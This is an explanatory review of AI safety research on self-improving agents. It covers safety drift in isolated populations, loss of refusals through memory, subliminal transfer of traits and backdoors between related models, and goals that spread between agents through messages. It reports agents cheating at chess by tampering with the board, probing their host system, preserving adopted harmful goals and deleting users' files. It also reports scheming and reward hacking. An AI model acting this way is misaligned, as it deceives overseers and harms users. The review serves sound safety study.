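AI can speed up research without setting off a process that keeps accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "self-sustaining acceleration" only for progress that speeds up even when the number of researchers, the amount of training compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. Fully automating research doesn't guarantee this, because new ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

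Their condition multiplies three quantities:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times \varepsilon_{R,C}\times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

Here $g_A$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a model of given ability takes less computing to train, and $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort. Their ratio measures how much progress research effort produces. The term $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ measures how much research effort increases as AI becomes more capable, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ measures how much AI capability increases as algorithms improve.

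Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the first ratio is 1. They set the last term, measured on the Epoch index, at 6.5, which means tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points. The product exceeds 1 only if $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since the launch of coding agents, which gives a product of about 0.6.

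The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year, instead of threefold. That figure would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but no company publishes the spending data needed to calculate the effect. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation back-of-the-envelope, and see evidence that the feedback is getting stronger.

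Their result is consistent with METR's. Anthropic's progress could double in speed while the company also adds staff and computers, but a self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without those additions.

An acceleration could also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues allow for AI that rapidly gets better at optimising algorithms but improves much less at other valuable work. The acceleration could also be short-lived. Suppose training has two necessary stages, each using half the computing, and AI reduces the computing needed for only one of them. Even if that stage eventually needs none, the total falls only by half. An important possibility for safety is that AI speeds up the work that makes models more capable but not the work of checking whether they behave as intended.

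### Automating alignment research

A hopeful answer is to have the agents do the safety work as well. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, each model may be able to help align its successor. Agents also work quickly and in large numbers, so alignment research could keep pace with capabilities research.

Anthropic has reported that in August 2026 its automated researchers mitigated all ten alignment failures they were given. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A method that works on 74% of similar problems would still succeed on all ten about one time in 20.

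Bowkis and colleagues argue that this plan could lead researchers to trust a dangerous model, even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage the work. They focus on the overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Their argument has four main premises.

- **Some of the work is hard to supervise.** Researchers can't safely release a powerful model just to see whether it does serious harm. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge what the results mean for real use. Experts may disagree about this, and their judgement may be wrong in systematic ways.
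- **The evidence is correlated.** Studies can share assumptions and methods, and agents with the same weights can share errors.
- **AI errors may be harder to spot than human ones.** Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones reviewers miss. Agents also make unfamiliar mistakes, produce more work than people can read closely, and may one day use arguments that people can't follow.
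- **Trial and error may come too late.** Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and later experiments corrected them. A mistaken safety assessment could put a misaligned model into use before anyone finds the error.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why correlation matters. Suppose researchers initially think it equally likely that a model is scheming or not, and that each of ten reassuring papers halves the odds of scheming. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten rest on one assumption about how the model works, that this assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and that the papers are worthless if it is. The probability of scheming is then

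$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 0.05,$$

or about 5%. This is 50 times the first estimate, although no individual paper contains a mistake. Asking more copies of the same agent to write more papers would barely reduce it if they all made the same assumption.

Anthropic's result addresses only part of this argument. Someone had identified the ten failures before giving them to the agents. Supervisors can measure a known failure before and after a fix, so this task is easier to supervise than a search for unnoticed failures. Fixing these ten also doesn't establish how likely the model is to have other failures.

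Bowkis and colleagues set aside the possibility that agents can't find alignment solutions at all, and the result is better evidence against that possibility than against their concern about hidden errors. How strongly it counts against that concern depends on whether the fixes also work on tests that the agents couldn't optimise for, because a better score on a test they could optimise for might only be reward hacking.

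This danger grows when agents also design the tests. People now usually define the measures that agents try to improve. If an agent proposes a flawed measure and others adopt it, the flaw affects all the research that builds on that measure, including work by agents that would not have made that mistake.

The case for worry is also incomplete, because Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect that reviewers will miss more errors in AI research than in human research but don't measure the difference. They concede that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, and the authors in the study by Kirgis and colleagues rejected the agents' work. Human researchers also share biases and seek reviewers' approval. The argument is strongest for future models that produce work beyond their reviewers' expertise.

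Better training might help, but both of the main approaches have unsolved problems. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones, but they would need some way to judge the harder tasks to know whether it does. They could also break a difficult judgement into smaller questions, for example by having two agents debate a claim in front of a human judge. Existing methods for this don't have a good way to recombine the answers when the evidence is correlated.

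Bowkis and colleagues propose a more direct test of whether reviewers can catch the errors. One team would prompt an agent to hide mistakes in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with help from other agents. Running the test with reviewing agents that share the first agent's weights, and again with agents built on a different model, would show how much using a different model helps reviewers catch mistakes.

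## Drift when systems learn only from one another

Human reviewers miss errors, but they bring in information that the agents didn't produce. A fully isolated population of agents receives no outside information. In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that an isolated population that keeps improving itself must become less safe over time, even if every system in it starts out well aligned.

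Their mathematics supports a weaker conclusion. Their experiments do show a loss of safety, but single agents that improve themselves lose safety too.

### The argument in symbols

Wang and colleagues treat a model as a probability distribution over all the texts it could produce. They compare it with an ideal distribution, $\pi^*$, which gives each text the probability it would have if the model met human safety standards. Safety here includes both factual accuracy and ethical behaviour. Nobody can write $\pi^*$ down, so it serves only as a point of comparison.

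The distance from the ideal is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(\pi^*\,\|\,P_t)=\sum_z \pi^*(z)\,\log\frac{\pi^*(z)}{P_t(z)},$$

where $P_t$ is the population's distribution in round $t$ and the sum runs over all texts $z$. It is zero when the two distributions match. If the ideal model always refuses a certain request and the population refuses it 70% of the time, the divergence is log(1/0.7), or about 0.36. At 50% it is about 0.69.

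In each improvement round, the $M$ agents first produce a shared set of $N$ training texts. Agent $m$ contributes with weight $w_m$, and a filter $f_t$ may favour some texts over others, provided that the filter itself depends only on the population:

$$P_t(z)\;\propto\; f_t(z)\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\,P_m^t(z).$$

Every agent then trains on these same $N$ texts by maximum likelihood, adjusting its weights to make the texts as probable as possible.

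The population is isolated if $\pi^*$ affects its next state only through its current state. Human standards shaped the original models, but nothing adds to that influence later. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives

$$I(\pi^*;X^{t+1})\le I(\pi^*;X^t).$$

Here $X^t$ is the list of all systems after round $t$, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one thing from another. The systems can rework the information they have about human standards, but they can't add to it.

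### How a rare safe behaviour disappears

The inequality doesn't make anything worse by itself. Wang and colleagues derive the decline from the limited number of texts in each round.

Suppose that one text in 1,000 contains a warning that two common medicines are dangerous together, and that the population trains on 1,000 of its own texts. The chance that none of them contains the warning is

$$(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.37.$$

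In 37% of cases, the warning is missing from the training data, so training makes other texts more probable without reinforcing the warning. A batch of 10,000 texts would almost certainly include it, but a warning ten times rarer would be missing from 37% of such batches.

The simplest learner copies the frequencies in the texts it learns from. If the warning appears in two of the 1,000 texts, the learner will include it in an average of two per 1,000 texts in the next round. Random increases and decreases in the rate balance out on average, but a rate that reaches zero can never recover. The warning disappears within five rounds in about 73% of such populations, and within 20 rounds in about 91%.

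If people replace five texts in every batch with examples of the warning, it can no longer be missing from the data, and a population that had lost it would learn it again. The inequality also stops applying, because each round brings in new information about the intended behaviour.

Someone has to know which rare behaviours need protecting, because five ordinary human texts, in which the warning is as rare as before, would include it only about once in 200 rounds. Too many examples would make the warning too common. With five examples of it in every batch, the frequency-copying learner would go from giving the warning 0.1% of the time to about 0.6% after one round, and the rate would keep rising.

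### Where the proof falls short

A population of systems that learn only from one another cannot gain information about human standards, but it doesn't have to lose any. It could store a copy of its starting models and consult it in every round. The copy would keep everything those models had learned about those standards, however much the working models changed.

In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) tested a related idea on three small models, training each one separately on problems it generated itself. The models refused 96–99% of harmful requests before training and about 70–75% after 500 steps. The researchers then repeated the training with a penalty for changing a set of internal features, fewer than 2% of the total, that drive refusals in the starting model. Refusals stayed above 95%, and the models' reasoning improved about as much as without the penalty.

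People supplied information about safety only at the beginning, through 1,429 prompts that the researchers used to find these features. The method can also make the model refuse harmless requests. Liu and colleagues give two different values for the strength of the penalty, 0.1 and 0.8, and in their comparison a value of 0.5 produced only about 90% refusals. The 95% figure therefore probably comes from the stronger setting, at which the model also refused up to 18% of harmless requests. Still, the result is evidence against the claim that safety must decline without fresh outside information.

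The inequality also has a technical problem. Wang and colleagues define $\pi^*$ as one fixed distribution, but mutual information with something fixed is always zero. The inequality only has content if $\pi^*$ is uncertain, for instance if the developers might have had one of several standards in mind and the models' weights contain clues about which. Even then, a model's weights can contain complete information about what people want while the model does something else.

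The decline itself comes from a separate assumption. Wang and colleagues suppose that if neither a behaviour $A$ nor anything similar appears in the training texts, its expected probability falls by at least a fixed fraction $\eta$, apart from a remainder $r_N$:

$$\mathbb{E}[P_{t+1}(A)]\le(1-\eta)\,P_t(A)+r_N.$$

If $\eta$ is 0.1 and the remainder is zero, a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000 falls to at most about 1 in 2,900 after ten rounds in which it is absent. If the remainder is positive, the decline could stop before reaching zero. Wang and colleagues don't measure $\eta$ or the remainder.

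Training a model to refuse to explain how to build a bomb may also keep it refusing to explain how to make a poison. When Liu and colleagues switched off the refusal features in a Llama model, its refusal rate fell from 96.2% to 48.7% on requests they hadn't used to find those features. This suggests that many refusals depend on the same features. If so, a single refusal in the training data may help preserve many others, but damage to those features would weaken them all.

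Divergence can also grow without the system becoming more dangerous. Suppose the ideal model always refuses a request and uses two wordings equally often. A population that also always refuses, but uses one wording 99% of the time, has a divergence of about 1.61, more than four times the 0.36 of the population that complied in 30% of cases. Wang and colleagues count both kinds of change as a loss of safety, even though refusing in the same words each time harms nobody.

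Wang and colleagues also compare the decline to the second law of thermodynamics, with safety as an ordered state that decays unless people keep supplying energy. The proof doesn't use this comparison, which can mislead. They describe agents that repeat one stock reply as approaching "heat death", a state of maximum entropy, but in information theory constant repetition has low entropy.

The formal result is narrower than the claim of impossibility. It describes what typically happens once a sizeable part of the acceptable texts has become rare in the population's output. This is a good reason to test isolated populations, but it doesn't show that all of them will become unsafe.

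### Twenty rounds with Qwen3-8B

Wang and colleagues also ran two small populations of agents for 20 rounds. All the agents used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. The first population used Dr. Zero, a method in which one model writes questions for another and both train by reinforcement learning. In the second, agents discussed a topic in each round and stored a summary in memory.

To test resistance to misuse, the researchers paired 50 harmful requests with an automated attack that searches for text that will make a model comply. They also rated the responses for harm from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). To test truthfulness, they used TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions.

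Under reinforcement learning, the attacks succeeded more often as the rounds went on. The average harmfulness score rose from 3.6 to 4.1, and the TruthfulQA scores fell. The population with memory lost its resistance to attack more slowly, but its truthfulness fell faster. Its agents may have stored each other's factual mistakes and built on them.

A starting score of 3.6 means that the attack already worked quite well on the original model, so the rise of 0.5 further weakened a model that was never robust against it.

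Neither population had a comparison group that received outside data. Wang and colleagues propose adding such data, filtering the training texts, and returning to earlier checkpoints, but they tested none of these remedies. They also didn't give a lone agent the same amount of training for comparison. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of isolation, having several systems, and further training.

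The experiments also don't match the theory closely. In the theory, a behaviour fades because it is missing by chance from the texts sampled for maximum-likelihood training, but reinforcement learning can also weaken a behaviour that does appear, if it scores badly. A Dr. Zero model practises on factual questions, which give it little occasion to refuse, so refusals are missing because of the choice of task rather than by chance. Stored memories affect behaviour in another way, by changing what an agent reads before it acts.

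It is also unclear how isolated the first population was. If Wang and colleagues kept Dr. Zero's access to Wikipedia, truthfulness fell even though the models could look up facts.

Another experiment shows why the missing comparison groups matter. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 232,000 posts written by AI agents on the social network Moltbook, and separately on the same amount of human writing from Reddit. At the strongest training setting, the model's accuracy on one version of TruthfulQA fell from 36.6% to 18.7% with the AI posts and to 21.4% with the Reddit posts. At the weakest setting, it fell further with the Reddit posts (to 20.9%) than with the AI posts (to 23.1%). Without the Reddit comparison, the drop after training on AI posts would look like the decline that Wang and colleagues predict.

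This was one round of training, so it can't show what happens when a population repeats the process. It does show that a falling TruthfulQA score is weak evidence of a problem specific to AI-written data. Human text doesn't protect a model just because people wrote it. Reddit posts come from outside the population, but most don't show how an AI assistant should behave.

### How closed Moltbook was

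Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a Reddit-like forum for AI agents. Wang and colleagues treat it as a real example of a closed population and illustrate their theory with threads from it. In one, agents invented a lobster religion called Crustafarianism, and others joined and wrote doctrines for it. In another, agents added details to a plan for destroying human civilisation instead of objecting. One agent proposed a compact symbolic language for machines, and others began to extend it.

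People had a large part in the activity on Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security firm Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed. Journalists at 404 Media found that a security flaw let people post as any agent.

Li then used the timing of posts to estimate how many agents were acting on their own. The software behind the agents wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were regular enough to look autonomous, and 54.8% were irregular enough to suggest human involvement. The rest were unclear. Li also traced six viral phenomena, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

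These percentages are rough because agents can post irregularly for technical reasons, and Li found no link between an agent's timing and other signs of human involvement, such as promotional content. But the 17,000 accounts and the security flaw are enough to show that the forum wasn't isolated.

Moltbook also differs from the theory because posting on the forum didn't retrain the agents' language models, so any lasting change had to go through an agent's notes or settings. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), a large study of the site, found little adaptation of any kind. The topics and meaning of agents' posts shifted only modestly, feedback didn't steer what they wrote, and direct contact didn't make them more alike. Most exchanges were also short, and in Li's data 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than continuing a conversation.

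The threads that Wang and colleagues selected aren't typical of the site either. Brach and colleagues used an automated classifier, which labeled anger as the main emotion in only 63 posts, or 0.03%. Some threads can also be read more mildly. In one that Wang and colleagues call a collusion attack, an agent posted a key for a paid AI service. Other agents joked about the leak but also warned against using the key and recommended replacing it. Leaks were still a real problem, as Brach and colleagues also found passwords and recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets.

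Moltbook shows that agents can encourage each other's bad ideas on a public forum. It isn't evidence that isolated training makes a population of agents unsafe, because these agents weren't isolated and weren't trained through their interactions on the forum.

### Single agents also lose safety

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) examined four things that a self-improving agent can change: its model, memory, tools and workflow. They found new risks in all four.

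To study changes to the model, the researchers tested systems such as Absolute Zero, in which a single model sets itself coding tasks and solves them. Safety scores fell in every model they tested. They checked two models every ten steps over 200 steps of training and saw a gradual decline, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A further round of safety training raised one model's score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original score.

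Memory alone had a larger effect in one test. A coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on software bugs for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% before this work to 54.4% with the saved strategies in its prompt, although its weights hadn't changed. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision raised the rate to 66.9%.

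The decline can also be sudden. In another experiment, a simulated customer service agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with good ratings. Its safety had collapsed by round 60, so a test after 50 rounds would have missed the problem.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at why harmless memories have this effect. They gave seven models memories only from harmless tasks, such as using websites or doing household chores, and kept the weights fixed. Across three sets of tests, harmful requests then succeeded more often with every model.

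One possible explanation was that the memories made the prompts longer, and long prompts can distract a model. To check this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded in a test of web-browsing agents.

| Model | No memories | With memories | Extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
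| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Length explains little of the increase, so the cause is mainly what the memories contain. Zhao and colleagues attribute the increase to a bias towards action. Records of completed tasks show an agent how to proceed but rarely when to stop. Retrieving more memories at once made the agents less safe, even though each memory was harmless.

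This resembles the missing-sample problem, except that a larger sample of the same tasks wouldn't help. In the medicine warning example, a safe behaviour had a 37% chance of being missing from the data. A memory built only from harmless tasks contains no refusals, because none of those tasks called for one.

Adding records of refusals helped, but the agents then also refused harmless requests more often. The example of the five added warnings has the same difficulty, because the system needs the missing behaviour in roughly the right proportion.

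*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between agents that change and agents that don't. The agents act as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. One copy of an agent may update its instructions, memory or tools as it works, while the other stays fixed. The benchmark has 48 task sequences, each ending with safety tests.

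In the main result, the agents that changed failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while their fixed counterparts failed none. The researchers had deliberately searched for this outcome, starting with tests that the fixed agent passed and revising them to find cases where only the changing agent failed. The result therefore shows that such failures exist, but not how common they are.

A better comparison includes every candidate test that the search produced. The changing agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32%), and the fixed ones failed 833 (24%). The search was looking for failures, so this difference of 8 percentage points may be larger than the difference in ordinary use. Change also helped in some cases. The changing agents passed 242 candidate tests that the fixed ones failed, though they failed 514 that the fixed ones passed.

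The changes also raised task completion in the 720 selected tests from 35.7% to 47.2%, so developers would want to keep them. Changes to tools led to the most safety failures. In one case, an agent wrote a tool that hid private details only when asked to, though it should have hidden them by default.

### What other systems add

Every step of the impossibility proof still works when $M$ is 1 and a single model trains on its own texts. The number of systems matters only because it changes the pool of training data, which can speed up or slow down the loss.

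Pooling can dilute a safe behaviour. Suppose ten agents contribute equally to a pool of 1,000 texts, and only agent A still gives the medicine warning, in about 1 in 100 of its texts. If A trained on 1,000 texts of its own, the chance that none contained the warning would be about 1 in 23,000. In the shared pool, only 1 text in 1,000 contains the warning on average, so the chance that none does is 37%.

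Shared data also makes agents lose the same behaviors at the same time. If all ten agents give the warning in one text out of 1,000 and train separately on 1,000 texts each, the chance that the warning is missing from all ten sets is about 1 in 22,000. If they all train on one pool of 1,000 texts, the chance that it is missing is 37%, the same as for a single agent, and no agent has a separate data set that might still contain it.

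But a population can also restore what one member has lost. If nine of the ten agents still give the warning in one text out of 100, the tenth will almost certainly see it in the pool. Similarly, in tests of coding ability in Group-Evolving Agents, a faulty agent recovered faster with a healthy partner than on its own. This protection requires the agents to stay different. In the model used by Wang and colleagues, all agents train on the same texts in every round, so those of the same design soon become nearly identical.

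A larger effect may come from combining several attempts and selecting the best. Shao and colleagues let a program improve a coding workflow for 20 rounds. The winning version had a single model make three attempts, then merged them or chose between them. The refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the selection step favored more detailed solutions, even when they were harmful.

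A selector that always preferred an answer to a refusal could produce this result. If one attempt is a refusal 36.3% of the time and the attempts are independent, the selector would refuse only when all three are refusals, which happens in $0.363^3$, or 4.8%, of cases. This is close to the 5.6% in the experiment, though the match may be partly luck because attempts by the same model aren't independent. A population whose acceptance test favours completeness could have the same problem, and each additional system would add another chance of a harmful answer.

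The evidence so far doesn't show that having several systems causes most of the loss. Self-training alone lowered the refusal rate by about 25 percentage points in the models Liu and colleagues studied, and memory alone lowered it by 45 points in one of Shao and colleagues' agents. Wang and colleagues used different models and tests, so subtracting these figures from theirs wouldn't show how much the other systems contributed.

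A fairly simple experiment could measure that effect. Researchers could train a lone model, a pair and a larger group from the same starting model, giving each agent the same tasks and amount of training. They would run each condition once in isolation and once with a few human examples of the intended behaviour in every round. If the lone model lost safety as quickly as the group, the cause would be self-training. If the group lost it faster, and only when isolated, Wang and colleagues' claim about AI societies would have much stronger support.

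## How traits and goals pass from one system to another

A population of AI systems can become less safe even if only one starts with a problem, because the others can acquire it. They may train on data that the affected model wrote, which can carry a trait without any visible sign. They may also read its messages and files, which can change an agent's goals without changing its weights.

### A preference hidden in numbers

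In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model could acquire a preference for owls by training on lists of numbers, an effect they named subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with small open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

The experiment uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The teacher is told to love a certain animal and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A program removes any answer that contains more than numbers and separators. The student trains on 10,000 of the remaining lists and never sees the instruction. The researchers then ask the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal is, 100 times each.

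Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training only on numbers from a teacher model with a strong preference for wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4%, depending on the training settings. A person checking the training data would not have seen any mention of wolves.

### Why the starting point matters

A toy model with two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, shows how this can happen. Both weights start at zero. The model's answers to number questions depend on $w_1 + w_2$, and its preference for owls depends on $w_2$ alone. A developer raises $w_2$ to 1 to create a teacher with a preference for owls. This also raises the teacher's number output to 1.

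A student whose weights start at zero trains to match that number output. Both weights affect the output equally, so training raises them equally, and the student ends with $w_1 = w_2 = 0.5$. It has acquired half of the teacher's fondness for owls from numbers alone. In a separately built model, fondness for owls might depend on a third weight that doesn't affect answers to number questions. That model could match the same numbers perfectly without becoming any fonder of owls.

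Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this for small training steps. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change $u$, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the output for some input responds to small changes in the weights. The teacher's output then differs from the original by about $Ju$. If the student takes one small step of size $\eta$ to reduce its squared error, its weights change by $v = \eta J^{\top} J u$, and therefore

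$$v \cdot u = \eta\,\|Ju\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's step never points away from the teacher, and it points partly towards the teacher whenever their outputs differ. This holds whatever the input is about. But the proof requires $J$ to be the same for both models, so they must share a starting point. It also doesn't guarantee that a particular trait will transfer, because the step may carry over other parts of the teacher's change.

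The experiments fit this condition. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) notes that the owl preference passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

### How robust the effect is

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a more detailed explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts mostly like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activity. A student that trains on the teacher's numbers learns a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared.

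This also helps explain why transfer fails between unrelated models, which represent the same idea differently. Adding a trait's vector to a Qwen model made it better at predicting its own number lists, but adding the corresponding vector to an OLMo model made that model worse at predicting Qwen's lists.

The effect is fragile. Nearly all the work on open models uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. The addition's rank limits how many independent directions it can change. Nief and colleagues found that the wolf preference was strongest at an intermediate rank of 32. It fell to 10.3% at rank 512, close to its starting level, and the effect disappeared when training changed all the weights.

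How often a student mentioned wolves also depended on the system prompt. The student that mentioned them 50.4% of the time had been trained with Qwen's usual system prompt, a short text that introduces the model. When the researchers removed that prompt for the test, the figure dropped to 12.9%. Another student was trained and tested with a prompt calling it ChatGPT, and it mentioned wolves up to 97.9% of the time.

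Results also vary by model. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models when the teacher's preference came from a prompt. These findings make accidental transfer look less likely than the first reports suggested, but they come from small models. Cloud and colleagues also found transfer in GPT-4.1 models trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI hasn't published the details of that service's training method.

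### More than a favourite animal

A favourite animal is a simple trait that a short instruction can produce. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether skills and conditional behaviour also transfer.

In one experiment, researchers trained a teacher model to count letters in lists of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. They then trained a student model on the teacher's answers to ordinary instructions, after removing anything related to counting or spelling. The student's accuracy rose to 59.8%. In a similar experiment, a control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%, so practice with such instructions doesn't explain the gain.

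Another teacher learned to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on number lists from this teacher answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names, and never for prompts with men's names. This is a simple backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, so a safety test that never used the trigger would miss it.

The result closest to a safety failure came from chess games against an engine so strong that the model could win only by tampering with the game, for instance by overwriting the board. The researchers steered a teacher to cheat in every game and had it write number lists. Students trained on these lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on lists from teachers that hadn't been steered towards cheating tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games.

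These experiments show only that traits can pass between models, and some needed favourable conditions. In the chess experiment and the main French one, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next words, which contain more information than the finished text. A company that trains one of its models on another has access to those probabilities, but an outsider copying published text usually doesn't. The student in the letter-counting experiment needed only the text.

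A student may also acquire a different trait from the one its teacher had. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 traits each for cities, animals and colours. Related preferences tended to increase together, and competing traits often increased more than the teacher's own trait. Testing a student only for its teacher's known problem could therefore miss what it learned.

### Defences against hidden traits

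Reading the data more carefully is unlikely to be enough. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that hidden transfer can survive faithful paraphrasing and can occur even when the text's meaning contradicts the trait.

Some defences act during training instead. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and Fan (2026) limit how far the student can move in a direction associated with the unwanted trait. This lowered the rate of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of accuracy, but developers must know which trait they want to block.

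*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that doesn't need this knowledge. It assumes that the trait shows up consistently across tasks, which may not be true of a backdoor, and the researchers tested it on only one model. Because a defence can also block useful learning, *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) compares defences by how much capability the student gains as well as how much of the unwanted trait it acquires.

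### When related models train one another

Systems that improve together often share a starting model, which is the condition for subliminal learning. The two models in Dr. Zero start as copies of each other, and a company may fine-tune several specialists from one base model. Coding agents that change only their harnesses can't pick up traits this way, because they don't train any weights.

In a made-up example, model A has an unwanted trait with a strength of 1, model B doesn't have it, and each round of training moves the student halfway towards its teacher. B trains on A's output and reaches 0.5. A then trains on B's output and falls to 0.75. If they keep taking turns, both settle at about 0.67.

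Both models now have the trait, though neither has it more strongly than A did at the start. A developer who compared them would find no difference, and couldn't find the cause by reading the data. In a larger population, the trait could be weaker. If ten models contributed equally to a pool and all learned to match it, and only A started with the trait, each would end at 0.1.

Imitation by itself therefore spreads a trait without making it stronger than it was in the original teacher, but selection can strengthen it. If cheating at chess wins games and the acceptance test keeps the winners, selection will favour the models with the strongest tendency to cheat. No published experiment in this line of work has followed a population of models through many rounds of selection.

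It is also unclear how much of this applies to models that learn from each other's scores. The experiments described here mostly involve imitation, whereas Dr. Zero uses reinforcement learning. However, *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* mentions research on hidden transfer through preference data, meaning records of which of two answers someone preferred. A judge might therefore pass on a trait by choosing between texts it didn't write.

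Using a teacher from another model family would probably block most of the hidden transfer. The student could still copy habits that are visible in the text, such as claiming that tests passed when nobody ran them. When a company's current model writes data for its successor, the risk of hidden transfer is greater if the successor starts from the same base model than if the company trains a new one from scratch.

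### Goals that spread through messages

An agent can also acquire a goal by reading what another agent writes. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied goals that, once an agent adopts them, lead it to pass them on to other agents. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, whose Claude models were among those tested.

In the first setting, six agents worked on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. One began with an extra goal and an instruction to spread it, but could only send messages. The others could also write code, edit shared files and keep notes. At the end, another model read each agent's notes, and the researchers counted the goal as adopted only if the notes clearly argued for it.

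The researchers treated two of the four goals as benign (whale welfare and AI welfare) and two as harmful (one country's dominance and AI dominance over people). They used an automated search to find versions that spread well, so the results show what a deliberate attempt can achieve rather than how often such goals arise by themselves.

Harmful goals generally spread less than benign ones. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen 3.5 model adopted the goal of AI dominance, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not. The goal of AI welfare spread among all these models except DeepSeek, which did not record it in its notes, apparently because it handled the task poorly.

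Adopting a harmful goal sometimes changed what the agents did. Groups of Gemini agents stopped working on the project and wrote files to preserve the new goal. They often discussed converting or shutting out agents that hadn't adopted it. More serious actions were rare. In one of 20 trials, agents sent commands to probe the system hosting them.

The layout of the network also affected how many agents adopted the goal. Far fewer did when the first agent could contact only one other, which then had to pass the goal to the rest.

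### A chain of agents without memory

Many agents lose their conversation when a session ends, which might stop a goal from spreading. To test this, the researchers had two agents exchange messages and then lose the conversation but keep their files. One of each agent's files was loaded into its instructions at the start of every session. An agent that had adopted the goal then exchanged messages with a new agent, forming a chain.

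In this setting, the researchers also tested four actions, ranging from leaving an advertisement in a file to deleting a user's files. The first agent passed these on in 61% of its meetings. Later agents did so 55% of the time if they had saved the action in their standing instructions, but only 17% if they had saved it elsewhere. Agents that had saved it elsewhere often failed to mention it at their next meeting.

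Of the agents that adopted an action, 88% had saved it in their instructions. The average success rate for later agents was therefore about

$$0.88 \times 0.55 + 0.12 \times 0.17 \approx 0.50.$$

At that rate, an action would tend to keep spreading if each agent met more than two new ones.

A model that rejected one harmful goal could still be susceptible in other ways. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had both rejected AI dominance but were about equally susceptible to the actions in the chain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to these actions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant.

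Broader goals often changed as they spread. In one chain, a message about AI rights lost its claim about rights and became a general practice of treating other agents as real. In another, a belief in American dominance turned into concern about the computer systems the agents ran on. The altered versions could spread as well as the originals did, so a test for the original goal might find nothing while altered versions kept spreading.

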